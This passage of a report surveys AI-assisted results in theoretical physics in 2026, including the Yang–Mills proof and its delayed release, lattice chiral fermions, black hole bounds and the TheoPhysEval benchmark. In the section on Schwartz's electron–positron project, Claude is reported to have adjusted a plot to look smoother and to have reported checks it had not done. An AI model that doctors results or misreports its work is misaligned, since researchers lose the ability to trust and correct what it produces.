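The two halves also need different methods. Making the lattice finer is difficult because of what happens at short distances, where the force is weak. The gap is a property of long distances, where the force is strong and the approximations behind Balaban's steps fail. In computer simulations, the lightest particle of pure Yang–Mills theory, a ball of gluons, has a little under twice the mass of the proton, but nobody has derived from the theory that its mass is even above zero.

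### From the announcement to the release

OpenAI announced the result together with two others, on the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and on a hypothesis about the difficulty of computation. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and explains that the company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand each result. For Yang–Mills it approached Gross, who had shared the 2004 Nobel Prize for asymptotic freedom. He formed a committee of five with Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov, Nikita Nekrasov and Jaffe. 4gravitons notes that Douglas had followed progress on the problem for twenty years and that Jaffe is a major figure in making such theories mathematically consistent. Jaffe also co-wrote the official statement of the problem.

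The committee chose to check the material before releasing it, so for two weeks nobody else could examine a proof that OpenAI had already announced. Mathematicians objected at once. On 27 October theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, quoted a public call for immediate release. The signatories pointed out that OpenAI had said it was waiting because the Lean code was unfinished, and that OpenAI now said the code was finished.

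On 3 November Douglas and colleagues reported that they were comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and promised a full day's notice of any release. Two days later Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the 1,147-page written proof would have to wait. The Lean code came out on 10 November, and the committee confirmed that it passed the machine check. According to Huxiu, the committee also admitted that its members had needed AI to make sense of the code and did not fully understand the proof.

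The remaining material followed on 25 November. In the accompanying statement, Douglas and colleagues defended the delay. They still thought a short, fixed period of checking was worthwhile, and compared it to the few days that preprint server moderators hold new papers. But they conceded that the same group should not both set and apply such a policy, and said they would not hold anything back until physicists had discussed the matter openly.

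Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, had also been using AI on the problem and posted their unfinished work online. OpenAI's proof came first, according to the company's own timeline, which 4gravitons cites. The close timing suggests that by autumn 2026 the problem was within reach of more than one company's models.

### What the committee found

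OpenAI's first formal theorem was a bit too weak, but the construction passed the committee's stronger tests. Still, the theorem did not quite match the company's announcement, even though OpenAI had every reason to get the wording right, and it took specialists in the subject to notice.

Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work its construction relies on. Without those credits, it is hard to judge how far the result is AI-led. OpenAI has published little about how its model found the proof.

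### The larger claims

Pure Yang–Mills theory was only the first part of what OpenAI announced. The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara, where Gross works, describes pure Yang–Mills theory as a subproblem of a larger result on QCD and "completions of the Standard Model". On 25 November, the committee released the material on these further claims, labelled as unassessed, with a note of the problems it already knew about.

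QCD is the natural next step. Its quarks weaken asymptotic freedom without destroying it, so there is good reason to expect the same kind of limit to exist. If the proof holds for QCD, it would establish that a theory describing real particles exists, whereas pure Yang–Mills theory describes only gluons, and no known matter consists of gluons alone.

Many physicists expect that the Standard Model as a whole has no exact limit by itself, because one of its forces, a close relative of electromagnetism, grows stronger at short distances. A completion is a larger theory that has an exact limit and behaves like the Standard Model at the energies of present experiments. OpenAI's candidate uses the symmetry group SU(5), which Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed in 1974 to unite the three forces. Experiments have since ruled out the simplest version, in which protons decay too quickly.

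This claim has drawn the harshest criticism. On the day of the release theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a critic who had looked through the material and called OpenAI's description of it "simply fraudulent". The critic's argument is that the construction contains no Higgs field and no symmetry breaking. In an SU(5) theory, symmetry breaking is what separates the single original force into the three that physicists observe, and the Higgs field gives the carriers of the weak force their mass. A theory without either might exist and still have nothing to do with the Standard Model. If the critic has described the construction correctly, "completion" is the wrong word for it, whatever Lean makes of the proof. The committee has yet to give its view. (A separate proposal for putting the Standard Model on a lattice, which Nathaniel Craig describes in OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard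 Model on a lattice*, does not depend on this one.)

### The case that the breakthrough has come

Even without any of this, the pure Yang–Mills result has a strong claim to be the breakthrough. The problem was already famous, having been on the Clay Mathematics Institute's list since 2000. Before 2026, mathematicians had not constructed any of the interacting four-dimensional theories that particle physicists use. Yang–Mills theory is also central to physics. DoNews counts four Nobel Prizes in Physics (1979, 1999, 2004 and 2013) for work that depends on it. Unlike the Navier–Stokes proof, which concerns flows that no real fluid could follow to the end, the Yang–Mills proof concerns the foundations of a theory that physicists believe to be almost exactly right.

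4gravitons had expected specialists to argue over what counted as a solution, but the committee wrote down tests that OpenAI's construction could pass or fail, and settled the essential point within about two weeks. If other problems in theoretical physics seem out of AI's reach because it is similarly unclear what would count as a solution, some of them may be easier for AI to solve than they look.

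The proof could also be useful. Physicists normally need only approximations and simulations, but 4gravitons observes that in a sufficiently controversial case they might want a proof to convince sceptics, and until now they had no exact theory to start from. The mass gap is now a question about a theory that mathematicians have constructed.

### The objections

Most physicists never doubted that the limit exists. One physicist quoted by Huxiu described the result as tidying up for extremely mathematical people. Experiments at particle accelerators had confirmed the theory's predictions decades earlier, and the proof has changed none of them. If the model had shown that the limit does not exist, the news would have been much bigger. Theorists would have had to explain why their calculations work so well, though they would probably have kept using them.

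That alone doesn't set the result apart from those in mathematics, because most number theorists had also believed the Riemann hypothesis. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis mattered more to number theorists than the Yang–Mills proof did to physicists. Number theorists had written many papers that assumed the hypothesis, and the proof turned the results in all of them into theorems. Few physicists had written a paper that assumed Yang–Mills theory exists in the mathematician's sense.

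Critics also dispute that OpenAI has solved half of a Millennium Prize Problem. According to Huxiu, they argue that the official problem description rules out "weak existence" proofs such as this one. A weak existence proof often shows only that the approximations stay within bounds, so that some sequence of ever finer grids must converge. Another sequence might converge to something else, and the limit might lack properties that the full problem demands. The committee's tests answer part of this objection by establishing that the theory is Yang–Mills theory, but they do not by themselves show that it meets every condition that Jaffe and Witten set. The prize is for a single theorem that covers both existence and the mass gap, and Antipov wrote on 1 December that the million-dollar question remains open.

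It may also seem odd to call the proof a breakthrough in physics when no physicist fully understands it. According to Huxiu, members of the team that used Claude have admitted that manuscripts of this kind can only be read with AI. A better explanation may come, and the committee plans meetings to work towards one. For now, physicists know that the theory exists but have learned little about why, and they would probably value an explanation more than the knowledge that it exists.

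The existence proof is a level 3 result on the five-level scale. Like the Navier–Stokes proof, it is AI-led in the sense that a model finished what mathematicians had begun, although the size of the AI's contribution is less certain here because the credits are missing. It doesn't reach level 4, because the theory is seventy-two years old and the proof explains nothing that physicists had found puzzling. The larger claims can't yet count at any level.

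A forecasting question on whether AI would prove an open statement in quantum field theory, as verified by a Lean check and a panel of specialists, should have resolved yes in November 2026, but a question specifically about the Millennium Prize Problem on Yang–Mills theory would still be open.

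## AI results on other open problems in theoretical physics

The Yang–Mills existence proof was the most famous AI result in theoretical physics in 2026, but AI systems also helped answer at least eight other open questions between February and November. The earliest concerned collisions that can't happen in ordinary spacetime. One in October concerned a gap in the definition of the Standard Model that had been open for more than fifty years.

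### Gluon amplitudes

Physicists predict the outcome of a particle collision by calculating a scattering amplitude, a complex number whose squared size gives the probability of that outcome. For gluons, the amplitude depends on their momenta and on each one's helicity, which is plus or minus depending on which way the gluon spins about its direction of motion. The standard method adds up Feynman diagrams, each representing one way the collision could happen. Even with only the simplest "tree" diagrams, which have no closed loops, the sum for n gluons has roughly n! terms. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found that this sum simplifies to a single term when exactly two gluons have minus helicity.

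Most physicists presumed that the tree-level scattering amplitude is zero when only one gluon has negative helicity. In February 2026, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues showed in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* that there is an exception, and gave a formula, found by an AI model, for part of it. The group included Andrew Strominger of Harvard, a leading theorist of black holes, and two people from OpenAI.

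The usual argument that the amplitude is zero relies on counting vectors. Each gluon contributes a polarisation vector, which describes the direction of its field. An amplitude is a plain number, so every polarisation vector has to combine with another vector, either a second polarisation vector or a momentum. Theorists have some freedom in choosing the polarisation vectors, and with one minus gluon they can make all n of them perpendicular to each other. Combining any two then gives zero, so each has to combine with a momentum instead. Momenta come only from the points where the lines of a diagram meet, and a tree diagram supplies at most n − 2 momenta. This is fewer than the n required, so the amplitude is zero.

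The exception depends on how that choice works. The momentum of a massless particle splits into two simpler objects, called spinors and written λ and λ̃, with two components each. From the spinors of particles i and j, theorists form the brackets

⟨ij⟩ = λᵢ¹λⱼ² − λᵢ²λⱼ¹ and [ij] = λ̃ᵢ¹λ̃ⱼ² − λ̃ᵢ²λ̃ⱼ¹

If gluon 1 is the minus gluon, the choice that makes all the polarisation vectors perpendicular puts ⟨1a⟩ in the denominator for every plus gluon a. When these brackets are zero, the argument fails because it requires dividing by zero.

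In ordinary spacetime, the two brackets ⟨ij⟩ and [ij] always have the same size, so they can only be zero together, when the two particles travel in the same direction. The brackets are independent in Klein space, a mathematical spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space, so ⟨ij⟩ can be zero for every pair of gluons while [ij] is not. Guevara and colleagues call this arrangement half-collinear.

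They then derived a recursion relation, which builds each half-collinear amplitude out of smaller ones and is equivalent to adding up the diagrams. Apart from standard factors, the amplitudes consist entirely of signs. If sgᵢⱼ is the sign of [ij], the three-gluon amplitude is sg₁₂ and the four-gluon amplitude is ½(sg₂₃ sg₄₁ + sg₁₂ sg₃₄). The five-gluon expression has eight terms, and the six-gluon expression has 32.

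The pattern becomes simpler if the minus gluon comes in and decays into n − 1 plus gluons. For this case GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, conjectured that for any n the amplitude is

A = ∏ ½(sg(m, m+1) + sg(1, 2…m)), for m from 2 to n − 1

where sg(1, 2…m) is the sign of the bracket between gluon 1 and the combined momentum of gluons 2 to m. Each factor is half the sum of two signs, so it can only be −1, 0 or +1, and the same is true of the whole amplitude. For six gluons, a product of four such factors replaces 32 terms.

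An internal OpenAI model proved the formula. The physicists checked the formula by hand against the recursion relation and confirmed that it obeys several identities that every gluon amplitude must satisfy. One is Steven Weinberg's soft theorem, which determines how an amplitude behaves as one particle's energy approaches zero.

This is a level 2 result, an open calculation within a given theory. The paper credits AI with the formula and its proof, but not with noticing the exception or deriving the recursion relation. The title also makes the result sound broader than it is. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (August 2026) derives the same amplitudes by another route and finds that beyond three particles they vanish except in the half-collinear case. Guevara and colleagues suggest that this exception may resolve a puzzle about a simplified version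 of Yang–Mills theory. The theory's classical equations have many complicated solutions, but its tree diagrams seemed to give almost no nonzero amplitudes.

In March 2026, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, again with help from GPT-5.2 Pro. A graviton's polarisation is like two copies of a gluon's, and each meeting point in a diagram supplies two momenta instead of one, so the counting argument fails in the same place. The February paper had already stated that the method would carry over directly, so this was a smaller step, also at level 2.

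### Radiation from cosmic strings

Cosmic strings are hypothetical threads of concentrated energy that may have formed as the early universe cooled. A closed loop of string would vibrate and give off gravitational waves at a basic frequency and its multiples. To find the power at the Nth multiple, physicists have to integrate over every direction the waves can travel. The integral depends on N and on an angle α that describes the loop's shape. Its denominator goes to zero in some directions, so the standard ways of expanding it fail. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) says that interest in the problem had revived because astronomers timing pulsars had seen signs of a gravitational-wave background, and cosmic strings might contribute to it.

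AI reached the answer in stages. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a physicist describes how GPT-5 Pro derived a formula for one class of strings. The formula agreed with his earlier simulations. He called the general case, for any α, the obvious next step and said that solving it would be worth a paper. He had collected similar unsolved problems over a 40-year research career.

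Less than four months later, Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026) published exact solutions for the general case in *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery*. All three work at Google, and they used its reasoning model Gemini Deep Think inside a search program. The model proposed steps in a derivation, the program compared the resulting formulas with numerical values, and the search continued from the attempts that passed this check. The neatest solution uses Gegenbauer polynomials, a family of functions that cancels the integral's troublesome denominator.

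Brenner and colleagues say that the system solved the problem autonomously. They also describe the prompts, the limits they placed on the search and the intermittent feedback that guided the model, so "autonomously" should be taken to mean that people did not supply the mathematics. The result is AI-led and belongs at level 2. It is easy to trust because anyone can choose values for N and α, evaluate the integral on a computer and compare the value with the system's answer.

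### A puzzle about jamming

Sand flows when poured but locks into a solid when packed tightly enough, although its grains never settle into a regular pattern. Physicists call this jamming. About ten years ago, Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on disordered systems, and Francesco Zamponi came across an unexplained mathematical relation in the theory of jamming. Skuse (2026) reports in *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI* that they solved the puzzle in July with Claude's help, and that the solution needed no radical new theory.

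The physicists had found the relation themselves and knew what they wanted to explain. It is a level 2 result, but it shows that AI was useful to two leading theorists, neither of whom works for an AI company, on a problem they had thought about for years.

### The Standard Model on a lattice

A more consequential result came in October. Physicists had long had a lattice version of the strong force, but not of the whole Standard Model, because the weak force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. Theorists call a theory with this asymmetry chiral. A particle's handedness is roughly the direction of its spin relative to its motion. Without a lattice version, physicists could define the Standard Model only as a series of small corrections to a theory without forces.

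When theorists put a left-handed particle on a lattice in the simplest way, unwanted copies appear. On a lattice with spacing a, the momentum p in the equations becomes sin(ap)/a, which is close to p when p is small. But the sine is zero again at p = π/a, and each zero behaves like another particle. Four dimensions give sixteen zeros, so the lattice contains sixteen particles instead of one, and half of them are right-handed. Kenneth Wilson's remedy gives the fifteen extra particles very large masses, but it also mixes left and right.

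In the 1990s Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger found a way to remove the copies and keep left- and right-handed states separate. In their method, which states count as left-handed depends on the surrounding force field, and theorists must choose a phase for each field, an angle that fixes how its contribution adds to the others. If the phases don't fit together, the theory loses gauge invariance, the symmetry that all its forces depend on. Martin Lüscher worked out consistent phases for forces like electromagnetism by shrinking the field gradually to zero. This approach fails for the weak and strong forces, because the shrinking can take the field outside the range where the construction works.

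Craig (2026), in *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*, replaced the shrinking with a sequence of finer lattices. Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist from Santa Barbara who was visiting OpenAI, worked with GPT-6 Astra. Their construction has four main steps:

1. Build a smooth field from the values on the original lattice, and sample it at a third of the original spacing, then a ninth, and so on.
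2. Compare the left-handed states on each lattice with those on the next. The differences die away quickly enough to add up to a finite rule for how the phase should change when the field changes.
3. Show that the phase comes back to where it started after any closed circuit through the possible fields.
4. Carry this out for the symmetry group SU(5), with a set of particles that contains one generation of the Standard Model, and then restrict the result to the Standard Model's own forces.

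Craig is unusually specific about who did what. He proposed a strategy for extending Lüscher's method but had not been able to prove that it worked in every case, according to Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026). The strategy changed over several rounds of discussion with Astra and outside experts, and the resulting proof was "Astra-led". Craig extensively rewrote what Astra had composed. He thanks two specialists, Maarten Golterman and Yigal Shamir, for questions throughout the project, and calls human experts essential to the result. The proof meets the working definition of AI-led, though the original idea was Craig's.

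Astra wrote the mathematical statements in Lean, and the code passed Lean's check. That check does not establish that the formal statements match those in the paper. Craig relied on AI agents for that comparison, so the Lean certificate is weaker evidence here than it was for the Riemann hypothesis. Craig adds that much can go wrong in physics even when every conclusion follows from its assumptions. He therefore tested a similar construction in two dimensions, where direct calculation is possible, and derived the four-dimensional result again by a different method.

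Better evidence came from outside in November, when Witten (2026), in *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions*, accepted that Craig had "finally constructed" a lattice version of chiral theories general enough to include the Standard Model. Witten also described a simpler variant, which another physicist, Hsu, had proposed independently. It keeps the force field on a lattice, extends it smoothly between the lattice points, and leaves the particles in continuous space, so the unwanted copies never appear. The phase then comes from a formula that mathematicians and physicists already understood. Witten mentions several roughly similar earlier proposals, which suggests that the problem may have been closer to a solution than its age implied.

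None of this will help anyone simulate the weak force soon. Lattice calculations normally sample field configurations at random, with each configuration's contribution used as its probability. In a chiral theory the contributions aren't positive numbers, so they can't serve as probabilities. Witten concludes that the lattice method works on a computer in principle, but not in practice by random sampling. Craig also leaves open whether his lattice theory has reflection positivity, which rules out negative probabilities, and whether it has a limit as the spacing goes to zero, so he calls it a "candidate" definition. Level 3 seems right because the result proves a long-sought statement about an established theory but gives physicists no new quantity to measure.

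### A limit on quantum computers

In early November, an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which is about where quantum computers get their power. A quantum computer can factor large numbers exponentially faster than any known method on an ordinary computer because it can exploit a hidden regularity in the problem. Theorists had asked since about 1999 whether an equally large speedup was possible on inputs with no regularity. They measure an algorithm's effort by the number of times it reads a bit of the input.

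Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis reduced this to a question about polynomials in 2008. Keller and Klein (2019) state their conjecture in *Quantum speedups need structure*. It concerns a polynomial f of degree d in n variables, each of which is +1 or −1. The values of f always lie between −1 and 1, and no variable is raised to a power higher than one. The influence of a variable measures how much f changes, on average, when that variable changes sign. The conjecture is that at least one variable has an influence of at least a positive constant times a fixed power of Var(f)/d, where Var(f) is the variance of f over random inputs.

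If a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input variables, of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can find the variable with the most influence, read it, put its value into the polynomial and repeat. If there is always an influential variable to read, the polynomial hardly varies after a moderate number of steps, and the computer can predict the quantum algorithm's answer on most inputs. The danger was that the influence might be spread so thinly over the variables that reading a few would reveal almost nothing.

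In *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* (2014), Aaronson and Ambainis proved a related limit for highly symmetrical problems with many possible outputs. If an ordinary algorithm needs R readings for such a problem, a quantum algorithm needs at least about the seventh root of R. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the general conjecture in November 2019 but withdrew it within a month, after Paata Ivanishvili found a flaw in one of its lemmas. Aaronson called the flaw probably fatal in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*.

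The successful proof came from the startup Physical Superintelligence, whose research system ran a non-public Anthropic model. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) reports that the system found the argument on the third day of a run. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had gone through and understood it, which nobody could yet say of the Yang–Mills proof.

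The theorem is clearly a level 3 result and AI-led, but it is less clearly a physics result. It limits what any quantum computer can do, though the proof is about polynomials and the result belongs as much to computer science as to physics.

### Two black hole results

On 10 November Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5.2 and said the model had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes (Willison 2026). Anthropic published *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) a week later. Both problems are set in anti-de Sitter space, a universe with negative curvature in which light can travel to the edge and back in a finite time. Theorists like this setting because Juan Maldacena found in 1997 that quantum gravity inside such a universe appears to be equivalent to a theory without gravity on its edge, called the dual theory. They can then turn a hard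 question about black holes into one about particles and fields.

In 1983 Stephen Hawking and Don Page calculated what happens when such a universe heats up. At low temperatures it contains a thin gas. Above a certain temperature a large black hole is more stable, and the change is abrupt, as when water boils. Their calculation corresponds to strong forces in the dual theory, where direct calculation is very difficult. Theorists can calculate directly when the forces are weak, and they wanted to know whether the change is still abrupt in that case.

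The answer depends on a single number. Theorists describe the state of the dual theory by a quantity u, which is zero in the cold phase and larger in the hot one. Near the transition, the free energy, which the system tends to minimise, is roughly proportional to

F(u) = A u² + B u⁴

The coefficient A falls through zero as the temperature rises. The most stable value of u grows smoothly from zero if B is positive, but jumps if B is negative, because a state far from zero then becomes more stable before A reaches zero. Without forces, B is exactly zero, so the outcome depends on the first correction from weak forces, which takes a long calculation with many diagrams. Claude completed this unfinished calculation, which Elia (2026) dates to 2003 in *Claude resuelve dos problemas abiertos sobre agujeros negros*.

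It is somewhat unclear which model deserves the credit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026) points out that the preprint, dated 7 November, gives the coefficient but attributes the work only to an internal Claude research model, without a version. This matters to anyone using the result to judge what a publicly available model can do, though it doesn't affect the physics.

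The other result concerns a universe with two dimensions of space and one of time, where black holes can exist but gravitational waves can't. Claude found a sharp upper bound on the mass of the lightest black hole, meaning that no argument from the same assumptions can improve it. The method, called the modular bootstrap, is simple enough to show in its original form.

Let the possible states of the universe have energies E, and let β be one divided by the temperature. The partition function Z(β) is the sum of e^(−βE) over all states. In the dual theory, space is a circle, and at a fixed temperature time behaves mathematically like a second circle, of length β. Exchanging the two circles changes nothing, which implies that

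Z(β) = Z(4π²/β)

The two sides refer to different temperatures, so this equation ties the light states, which dominate when the universe is cold, to the heavy ones, which matter when it is hot. At β = 2π the two temperatures coincide. Taking the first derivative of the equation there gives

Σ E e^(−2πE) = 0

where the sum runs over all states. Empty space has the negative energy −c/12, where c is a number that is larger the weaker gravity is. Some other states must therefore have positive energy to balance it. The third derivative gives another equation, and a suitable combination of the two is

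Σ E (E + c/12)(E − c/12 − 3/(2π)) e^(−2πE) = 0

Empty space contributes nothing to this sum, because its value of E + c/12 is zero. If every other state had an energy above c/12 + 3/(2π), every remaining term would be positive and the sum could not be zero. So at least one other state must have an energy of at most c/12 + 3/(2π), or about c/12 + 0.48.

Simeon Hellerman published a bound of this kind in 2009. His version also excludes ripples at the edge of the universe, which would otherwise satisfy the bound trivially, and excluding them hardly changes the constant. Measured from empty space, his limit is about c/6, whereas in classical gravity the lightest black hole is at about c/12. By 2019 other theorists had used more derivatives and a computer to lower the limit to about c/9.1. All this work uses the same equation for Z, and the difficulty is finding the combination of its consequences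 that gives the strongest limit.

Both black hole results belong at level 2. The bound is arguably level 3 because it is a theorem, but few people outside the field had heard of the question. Astronomers cannot check either answer with a telescope, and the results' standing will depend on whether other theorists can reproduce the calculations.

### The pattern over ten months

The table compares what people already had when the AI began work, since this seems to matter more than the branch of physics.

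| Date in 2026 | Problem | What could test an answer | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| February and March | Gluon and graviton amplitudes in Klein space | Amplitudes for small numbers of particles, and known identities | 2 |
| March | Radiation from cosmic strings | Numerical values of the integral | 2 |
| July | Jamming | A relation that physicists had found a decade earlier | 2 |
| October | The Standard Model on a lattice | Lüscher's conditions for consistent phases | 3 |
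| November | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | An exact statement that Lean can check | 3 |
| November | Hawking–Page transition at weak coupling | A repeat of a well-defined calculation | 2 |
| November | Lightest black hole in three-dimensional spacetime | The equation for Z, and earlier bounds | 2 |

All of these problems came from physicists or computer scientists, who had published them or kept them on a private list. An AI that only solves problems people have already formulated can still be very productive, because theorists have many of them. But people also turned the vague puzzles into definite tasks. Strominger's group knew which amplitudes to look at, and Craig knew that meeting Lüscher's conditions would be enough.

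Each of these problems had a way to recognise a right answer, though not always a finished formula to aim for. For jamming, the relation was known but the explanation was missing. The gluon formula was new, but the model had short examples to generalise from. For cosmic strings, it had only numbers to match. The closest to an exception in these months was Venkatesa Chandrasekaran's proposed theory of quantum gravity, which *GPT-6 против Claude* (Antipov, 2026) reports was disputed almost at once.

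The results became more important over time. In February an AI model generalised a pattern from a few examples in an unphysical spacetime. By October another had led a proof that fills most of a paper of about 120 pages and concerns the forces that act on ordinary matter. But there are too few results to infer a steady trend, and the two black hole results, which came after Craig's, are less important than his. Most of the results also come from AI companies or people working with them, and companies choose what to announce. Nobody outside the companies knows how many physics problems their models tried and failed to solve.

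Very few of the results describe the actual universe. Some are set in Klein space, anti-de Sitter space or a universe with two dimensions of space, none of which matches our own, and nobody has observed a cosmic string. Jamming happens in real sand, and the Standard Model describes real particles, but in both cases the AI helped to strengthen the basis for existing knowledge. The cosmic-string formula is the closest to a measurement. If cosmic strings exist, astronomers could use it to predict their gravitational waves and search for them in the timing of pulsars.

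## The view that physics will follow within a year or two

In every case so far, people chose the question that the AI answered. Matthew Schwartz, a particle theorist at Harvard, expects this to change quickly. He predicts that by summer 2027 AI will take most of the creative steps in a research project and write the paper on its own, and that a year later people won't understand what it is doing. Guokr's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese retelling of Kagan-Kans's interviews with physicists, reports this forecast, along with Scott Aaronson's comment that some physicists he knows think their subject is six to twelve months behind mathematics.

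### The forecasters and their ties

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has claimed that AI will bring decades of progress within a few years. In September 2025, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, he suggested to the physicist David Deutsch that language models might solve quantum gravity in a few years. Business Today's *‘We’ve crossed a major threshold’* (2025) reports that by November OpenAI expected small scientific discoveries by 2026 and major breakthroughs by 2028. The gluon formula of February 2026 was arguably a small discovery of this kind.

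Schwartz came to his forecast more gradually. In March 2026 he told a meeting of the American Physical Society that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years (Chua 2026, *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*). He measured intelligence by the number of parameters in a model, which is crude. He also rated the models against graduate students. According to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, he put them at the level of a first-year student around August 2025 and a second-year student by December, and expected them to reach PhD level in roughly another year.

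Several of these optimists have ties to AI companies. Schwartz does not work for Anthropic, but the company has given him free computing and published his guest articles. Aaronson worked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024. Miller and Chang (2026), in *ИИ перевернул математику. На очереди физика?*, the Russian version of a New York Times article, quote Michael Brenner, who holds posts at both Harvard and Google and wishes he were a graduate student now. They also quote Jim Halverson of Northeastern University, who advises the startup Physical Superintelligence and hopes that physicists will use AI to build "intellectual skyscrapers". People in this position know what the newest models can do because they have used them more than most, but they also have reasons to speak well of them. Matthew Ginsberg also works at an AI company, Google DeepMind, but he followed Schwartz at the March meeting and,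 speaking for himself, strongly disagreed with him.

### TheoPhysEval

The best evidence for a short timetable comes from a test that Suvrat Raju of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru began in spring 2026, while on sabbatical at Google DeepMind. Raju gave an AI model a problem he had solved but never published, so it could not have memorised the answer. The model got it wrong but came close, and solved it after a few hints. He and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind then asked other theorists for problems of the same kind.

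*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the 50 problems that resulted. Each had to belong to current research and have an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Some contributors used unpublished results from their notes. More often, contributors changed a problem from one of their recent papers enough that the old answer was of no help. Huxiu reports that collecting the problems took about half a year and that they became harder with each new generation of models. But Raju's group did not drop a problem just because an AI could solve it, since they wanted the set to represent ordinary research.

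One problem is to find the Page time of a black hole in a universe with four spacetime dimensions, which is roughly when information begins to come out of the black hole. Raju and several colleagues had published a similar calculation in five dimensions. The solver must find that paper, adapt the equations to four dimensions and write a program to solve them, taking care at the end points, where the equations become singular. Raju needed about a day, even though he had helped write the original paper. Two of the weaker AI agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer.

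Each agent received one prompt per problem and no hints. It could write and run code, and in one version of the test it could also search the web. The organisers had converted every answer into numbers so that a program could mark them.

| Agent | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 |
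| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek) | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | 21 | 26 |

The top score rose quickly, according to Kagan-Kans. At a colloquium in September, Raju reported that leading models could solve about 60% of the problems. When the full set was ready, Astra solved nearly 90%. The organisers gave Astra the human solutions to the problems it had apparently failed and asked it to find its mistakes. Its output attributed the mistakes to the human solutions. The contributors checked their work, found subtle errors and corrected them, which raised Astra's score to 49 out of 50. Andreas Karch, who had written one of the faulty solutions, then began sending Astra his old papers. The computing for all the problems cost $116.28, or about $2.37 per correct answer.

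The organisers ran each agent only once. If the 50 problems were a random sample of such calculations, a score of 49 would be consistent with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%, so Astra's lead over Opus may be luck. Some contributors had used AI to help solve their own problems, so an answer could have leaked into a model. Neither weakness changes the overall result much. There is also no sign that DeepMind's involvement helped Google, whose model came third.

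A more important limitation is that the test contains no important open problems, because Raju and Netrapalli advised contributors to publish any important result instead of submitting it. Chandra and colleagues call its contents "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist uses known techniques to extend a known result.

None of the five agents solved the remaining problem, which gave them a curve and asked for a differential equation that would produce it. The solution involves a play on the question's wording. The organisers kept the problem because researchers also have to work backwards from imprecise data to the physics behind them, sometimes by bending the rules. It probably resembles a discovery more than any other problem in the set does, though a single trick question is weak evidence of what the agents can do.

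Until September, other tests suggested that AI was still poor at physics. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level challenges. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists, mostly at Yale, check six such tests, and found that most of the apparent errors came from faulty questions, wrong answer keys or bad marking. In one case, an automatic marker gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. On the part of CritPt that they checked, the model scored about 83% before they changed any questions and 87.5% after repairs.

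Their evidence from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam is weaker. The score rose from 47% to 79% because the auditors discarded all but 116 of the 202 questions, while the average number of correct answers fell from about 96 to about 91. The auditors had also looked for faults only among questions that GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Still, the CritPt result and TheoPhysEval both indicate that well-defined calculations are no longer a serious obstacle for the best models.

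### What physicists do with AI

Schwartz's own work shows how fast this happened. In December 2025 he guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. The standard approximations fail at one point in the distribution of the spray's possible shapes, and the project was to correct the prediction there. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz estimates that the project took two weeks instead of the usual year.

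Schwartz had to supervise Claude closely. It adjusted one plot because the curve did not look smooth enough, and reported checks that it hadn't done. It also copied the paper's central formula from a different physical system without changing it. Schwartz needed hours to confirm that this was the problem, but Claude then derived the right formula after a short instruction. He concluded that "AI is not doing end-to-end science yet".

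By October 2026 he was running 20 sessions at once, each on a different problem with 10 to 20 agents. DeepTech's *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026) reports that he and Claude had worked through 36 problems in 18 fields in three months. They used BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations that they had built together.

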